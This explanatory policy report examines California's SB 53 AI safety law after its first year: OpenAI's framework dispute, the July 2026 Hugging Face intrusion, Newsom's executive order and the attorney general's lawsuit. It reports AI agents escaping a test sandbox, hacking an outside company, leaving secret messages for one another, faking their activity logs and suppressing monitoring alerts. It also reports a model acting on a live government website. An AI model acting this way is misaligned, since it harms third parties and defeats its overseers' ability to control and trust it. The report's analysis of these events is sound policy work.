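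The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it keep making progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, separately tested it on multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but for autonomy it considered it enough that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability. If it had applied the more cautious standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

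Self-written rules are under the most strain when a company has to judge its own model. OpenAI decided whether its model was autonomous, and would have had to delay or restrict the model if it was. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, and there is no proof that OpenAI did.

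There was less dispute about whether OpenAI had the safeguards than about whether the framework required them, because OpenAI had come close to admitting that it didn't have them. It had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for about five months, but it reviewed their activity only afterward. It conceded in the system card that such monitoring "does not protect against harm" in the way its own standard for internal use would require.

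### Who decides what a promise means?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI could have clarified the wording before releasing the model, and the dispute would then have been about whether the change was wise.

The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. An investigator would have to decide what the disputed table meant. SB 53 has no specific rule for interpreting an ambiguous safety framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, but that practice may not apply because a framework is not a contract. The law also protects reasonable statements made in good faith, which might help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public but would not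 obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework.

Any penalty would also be tiny for OpenAI, which Gallagher notes had a valuation of $730 billion. The case would matter more as a precedent, because a ruling against OpenAI would show companies that they have to follow the ordinary meaning of their promises.

Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex case followed that pattern. It became public because OpenAI had published both the promise and the facts that cast doubt on it, so a company that described its safeguards less candidly would have been harder to accuse.

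Google had a similar disagreement with the Midas Project the same month. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". On February 12, it released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations still applied, then said Google had done additional ones. Gallagher suspects the update ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later.

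Gallagher argues that independent audits would not be enough to settle such cases as long as companies write their own standards. An independent board writes the accounting standards for financial reporting, and Gallagher wants something similar for AI.

OpenAI's newer framework avoids the problem in the table because it does not list misalignment safeguards for any level of hacking ability. A company official therefore no longer has to decide whether those safeguards are required only when a model has autonomy. OpenAI did not present this as a response to the dispute, and the Preparedness Framework still applies as company policy. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

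### What the state knows

OES's first annual summary of the incident reports it receives is not due until January 2027. Until then, people outside the government can't tell from the law's own reporting how many reports developers have submitted, if any.

The state said that the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The first annual summary could therefore list zero incidents even though a serious one had occurred.

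By December, a large developer that followed the law's usual quarterly schedule should also have sent OES several summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. These might contain the best evidence the law has produced, since outsiders know least about how companies use unreleased models. But the annual report only has to cover incidents, so the public may never see even an anonymized version of these summaries.

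The reports can be useful even while secret, because legislators who see them might learn enough to change the law. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for broader incident reporting and independent testing, after a state agency had consulted OES. The July intrusion alone could explain those recommendations, so they are weak evidence of what OES's files contain.

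### Two assessments after a year

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (November 10, 2026), gave SB 53 a mostly favorable assessment. They wrote that formerly hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns", citing cases in which models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

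In 2024, a critic could say that a model breaking into other people's computers was only a scenario. That is no longer true. But these events are better evidence of what models can do, and sometimes will do, than of how much harm will follow. None of them killed dozens of people or caused $1 billion in damage, so someone can accept that they happened and still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

The evidence also came mostly from outside SB 53's reporting system. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI revealed the July incident itself, that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar ones, and that none of them triggered the law. SB 53 was meant to generate evidence, but it did not require companies to report these incidents, which were some of the most important evidence of its first year.

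Singer and colleagues argued that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They wanted California to develop better ways to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research. They also thought the state's early decisions would matter for years. It has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones.

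The disputes of 2026 show why the level of detail in companies' frameworks matters. If California accepts a framework that promises only "appropriate" measures, other companies will have little reason to promise more. Singer and colleagues wrote that SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That seems generous, since nobody in the state government has to check a framework before a company releases a model.

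Several of the study's contributors have ties to its subject. Bommasani and colleagues list Singer and Ian Klaus among the writers of the California Report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group that produced it. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at OES. Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. They did this work before changing jobs, and the study discloses the moves. Still, its favorable view of "trust but verify" comes partly from people who designed the approach, which also makes their conclusion that the law needs strengthening more persuasive.

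The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, reached a compatible conclusion in October. In its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compared the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Agreement from such different institutions suggests that disclosure has become the least controversial part of AI regulation.

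Bailey's argument about speed is a good reason not to write today's best test into a statute, since developers may make it obsolete within a year. But flexibility also lets a company adjust its promises in response to commercial pressure. xAI could have replaced MASK with a better test of honesty and set a new limit. Instead, it kept the freedom to decide case by case, so the public no longer has a number to check.

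## What did the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 show about the law?

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, involved about 700 agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with little human direction), and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

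California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion to the state. Less than six weeks after an OES official said so publicly, Governor Newsom asked for advice on changing the definition that had excluded it.

### Which condition the intrusion failed

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He was clearly right about three of the law's four kinds of incident, because those three require a catastrophe or at least an injury. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but they injured nobody.

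The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the intrusion, because it also counted a loss of control that caused financial or property damage, and Hugging Face had to contain the intruders and investigate their actions. The San Francisco Public Press noticed the general problem in 2025, when it described the final law's treatment of hacked code as "no harm, no need to report".

That leaves the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the public facts with each part of that definition and found some doubt about whether each part was met.

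In July, it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI. They may simply have used every available means to complete their task, and nothing published by then showed that they had tried to hide what they did. In late August, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Those findings remove most of the doubt about deception, but they were published after Snow had given the state's view.

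The law exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the exemption "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exemption arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words better, because the behavior in question is deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and a hacking test does not obviously invite that. OpenAI had asked the models to defeat the defenses inside the test, not those around it. KQED's reading still has some merit, since a model told to break through security might be expected to try whatever security it meets.

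Last, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this condition the hardest to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass injury. They added that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, so ability alone can't satisfy the condition.

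The law does not settle whether "increased" refers only to the relative change in risk or also requires the resulting risk to be large. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an official used to expect one unsupervised attack of this kind every 20 years, and thought that one in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe would be about 1 in 20,000 a year. If the official now expects five such attacks a year, the risk rises to about 1 in 200, a hundredfold increase. The increase would still be hundredfold if only one attack in a million caused a catastrophe. The official can therefore work out the relative change without knowing what share of attacks would cause a catastrophe, which is the most speculative number in the calculation. Nobody knows that number, and the official would need it to judge whether the resulting risk is large.

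OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, though the August findings made it harder to defend. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to collect reports of every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but few breaches involve a company's own models attacking someone else.

Arnold and Llerena mainly objected to the order of events that the definition assumes. A company has to work out whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has grown before it knows that it must report, even though reports are meant to help people work this out. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws have the same problem.

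### What it did to the objection

The eight members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 had called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and others had called them science fiction. After the intrusion, Wiener told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong."

He was right about loss of control. The intrusion showed that a frontier model can escape its developer's control and attack a company that has nothing to do with the test, so nobody can now reasonably call that risk imaginary. The intrusion is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. To cause $1 billion in damage, they would have needed a different aim or a far more fragile target, and a skeptic can still think that unlikely.

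But in 2024 the skeptics also doubted the earlier steps. It was unclear whether models would, outside a contrived experiment, do serious things that nobody had asked for, whether many of them would cooperate, and whether the developer would notice in time. The July events resolved these questions, mostly in the direction SB 1047's supporters had feared. People still disagree about how bad such an event could get.

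The intrusion was also a real example of the near misses that legislators had mostly left off the reporting list, partly to satisfy opponents.

### The case for leaving it out

SB 53's silence can be read more favorably. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody was at physical risk. The companies told the public within days, without an order from California. Other laws already cover computer break-ins, so a statute about mass casualties doesn't need to cover them too.

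The missing safeguards explain why the models were willing to hack, but not why they went outside the test. Every new generation of models will go through a similar stage, because developers have to test a model without its safeguards to learn how dangerous it is. During that stage the public depends on containment and monitoring, both of which failed in July.

The better argument is that OpenAI voluntarily published a good deal and let outsiders investigate. But Hugging Face had caught the intruders and gone public first, so the case can't show whether OpenAI would have come forward anyway. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he alleged that the company had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but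 had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reported.

OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could examine 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Their report is therefore good evidence about the models' behavior but not about the company's.

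GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had no right to demand such a notice. GovAI considers the European rules inadequate as well, because they do not require an independent investigation. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) criticizes the American state laws for requiring reports without specifying what evidence a developer must preserve.

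California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may have learned something from the confidential summaries that large developers send it about risks from their internal use of their models. But the duty to send them, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, covers only assessments the company has made, and it is unclear whether testing a model counts as using it.

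A wider reporting duty seems unlikely to have buried important reports under trivial ones, a risk the working group had warned about. If all 80 of OpenAI's incidents had been reportable, OES would have received 80 short documents from one of the largest developers in the world. A small team could have read them even if several competitors had sent as many. Arnold and Llerena proposed a sensible compromise, with broad definitions where a report is brief and narrow ones for more burdensome duties. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm, and of anything unexpected that reveals advanced abilities or a security failure.

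### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, called the veto a mistake. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that SB 1047 would have required companies to take more measures against losses of control. These are separate claims, because a law could have required OpenAI to report the intrusion without helping to prevent it.

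Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047's list of incidents included a model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of controls. The bill did not require an injury and had no exemption for tests.

The incident still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, a condition similar to the one in SB 53 that caused the most doubt. OpenAI could have argued, as Arnold and Llerena suggested for SB 53, that a theft of test answers was too distant from a disaster. That argument would have been harder to make than under SB 53, because the increase did not have to be "material" and the damage threshold was $500 million instead of $1 billion.

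The case that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion is weaker. Its best-known rule, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, would not have stopped this test. The version that the California Legislature passed exempted developers from the ban if they used a model only for training or "reasonable evaluation". A lawyer could argue that it was not reasonable to test a model skilled at hacking in a poorly contained environment, but a developer probably would not have canceled the test for that reason.

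The shutdown duty would not have helped much either. A company can shut down a model only once it knows that something is wrong, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to the test. OpenAI lacked good monitoring. SB 1047 would have dealt with that indirectly, by requiring developers to write and follow a safety protocol that showed reasonable care. An auditor might have asked who was watching the agents during tests and found the monitoring inadequate. But the yearly audits were to begin only in 2026, so OpenAI might not have completed its first one by July.

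A former OpenAI employee gave Mission Local a more modest estimate, that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That looks roughly right for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from January 2026. California does not expect to finish its rules for auditors until 2027.

So the text supports the claim that the veto deprived the state of information and legal power, but it does not show that signing the bill would have prevented the intrusion. The incident is also not evidence about the harms that opponents had predicted, since SB 1047 never took effect. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another California Democrat in Congress, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI. Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was a strong but unfinished law. He was running for Congress that year and had reasons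 to defend both of his bills.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. A year earlier it had asked Newsom to treat companies like itself as automatically compliant with the state's rules, and in 2024 it had opposed SB 1047.

The request could be seen as an attempt by OpenAI to burden its rivals. OpenAI was already paying for tighter test environments and more monitoring, and a law that required the same of everyone would remove its cost disadvantage. Such fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, later spoke of advancing "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

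The suspicion deserves more weight if the new duties would apply to every developer above the compute threshold, because startups would find them harder to afford than large frontier developers such as Google and Meta would. But a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. Anthropic made much the same calculation when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and its interest did not make the disclosure rules worse.

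The request weakens one version of the speculative-risk objection. Critics had asked why a state should impose duties on developers over purely theoretical dangers. By August, one developer was asking for more duties because of something its own models had done.

### Newsom's order and the audit laws

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks, which SB 53 lacks. Senate Bill 813 sets up certification for independent verification organizations, which would assess AI models for safety. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom then asked for advice on whether to require frontier developers to hire such outside assessors, which suggests that neither law does.

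He did so on September 18, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations and until December 1, 2027 to complete the groundwork for regulating auditors. He also told it to consult OES and national experts and to report by November 16 on whether four changes would be feasible and effective:

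- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, to carry out periodic audits
- having such organizations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control, including the ones that developers had recently reported

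The bill that Newsom vetoed had included audits and a shutdown capability. His explanation had also changed. In his veto message he had called for empirical evidence, and in the order he listed some. He wrote that agents had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and that individuals had apparently tried to create biological weapons with AI products. Newsom's spokesperson denied any inconsistency, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

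That defense is partly fair. The legislature provided for a yearly review of SB 53's definitions, but the first is not due until 2027, and the state received nothing through the reporting system that it could use to decide on an update. Newsom acted on news reports and what the companies chose to publish.

### What the experts recommended

The Governor of California released the recommendations on November 18. They went further than SB 1047 in several respects. The four advisers were Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Rob Reich of Stanford; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The table draws on the announcement and on Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

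| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | No auditor | Possibly the state |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty | Developer must show it can; state can order it in an emergency |
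| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| AI that develops AI | No specific rule | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosure of the computing used; state power to set a cap |

The advisers also wanted to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 leaves out.

Having the state assign auditors would address their dependence on the laboratories. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The limits OpenAI placed on the August investigation show that this pressure can affect even a respected organization.

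The intrusion is direct evidence for wider reporting and for outside checks on how companies contain and monitor their models. It is weaker evidence for an emergency shutdown power, because the state could not have ordered OpenAI to stop agents that OpenAI did not know were loose. Such a power would be more useful in a slower emergency, or against a company that refused to act.

The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input, has the least connection to the events of July. The danger that AI development could move faster than anyone can supervise it is a forecast, though it may be a good reason for a cap. Anyone who accepted Newsom's standard of evidence in 2024 could raise the speculative-risk objection to this cap, and it would be about as strong as it was then.

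None of this is law yet. Legislators can start introducing bills on December 7. Newsom is about to leave office, and according to Lost Coast Outpost, his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

The federal government had meanwhile taken up incident reporting, which many of SB 1047's opponents wanted to leave to it. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version failed to load. A new White House task force then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report of the visa applications, because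 they hurt nobody. The White House demand is broader than California's law, but the task force was still designing a process for it, and the guidance that federal agencies published that month was voluntary.

### The lawsuit

Bonta filed his lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16 under laws much older than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisances, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. SB 53 could still come into the case, because a plaintiff can show that a practice was unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law by showing that it violated another statute.

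Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, even though it had for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This is close to what SB 53 penalizes, but the law covers only promises in a company's published framework, and OpenAI's framework under the law makes few specific promises.

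The remedies may also explain Bonta's choice. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't list an injunction. Under the older laws, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But courts sometimes count each misleading statement to each customer as a separate violation, and OpenAI has many customers.

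Boone reports that Pusateri answered that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to work with the attorney general. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but according to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

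Bonta cites a fact that might matter more under SB 53 than the intrusion. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations would not apply, and OpenAI would have had to report the episode unless it could argue that it did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

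Bonta also wrote that talk of the attack had "evoked science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Opponents of SB 1047 had used "science fiction" in 2024 to argue that developers should not have to prepare for such events, whereas Bonta used it to argue that a developer can't excuse itself by treating such an attack as extraordinary.

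If the case reaches judgment, the court will have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate for such a test. Lofgren warned in 2024 that the science was too immature for courts to do this, and SB 53 mostly avoids requiring it by holding companies to their own promises. Without a standard in the statute, a judge would have to find one in laws written long before frontier models existed.
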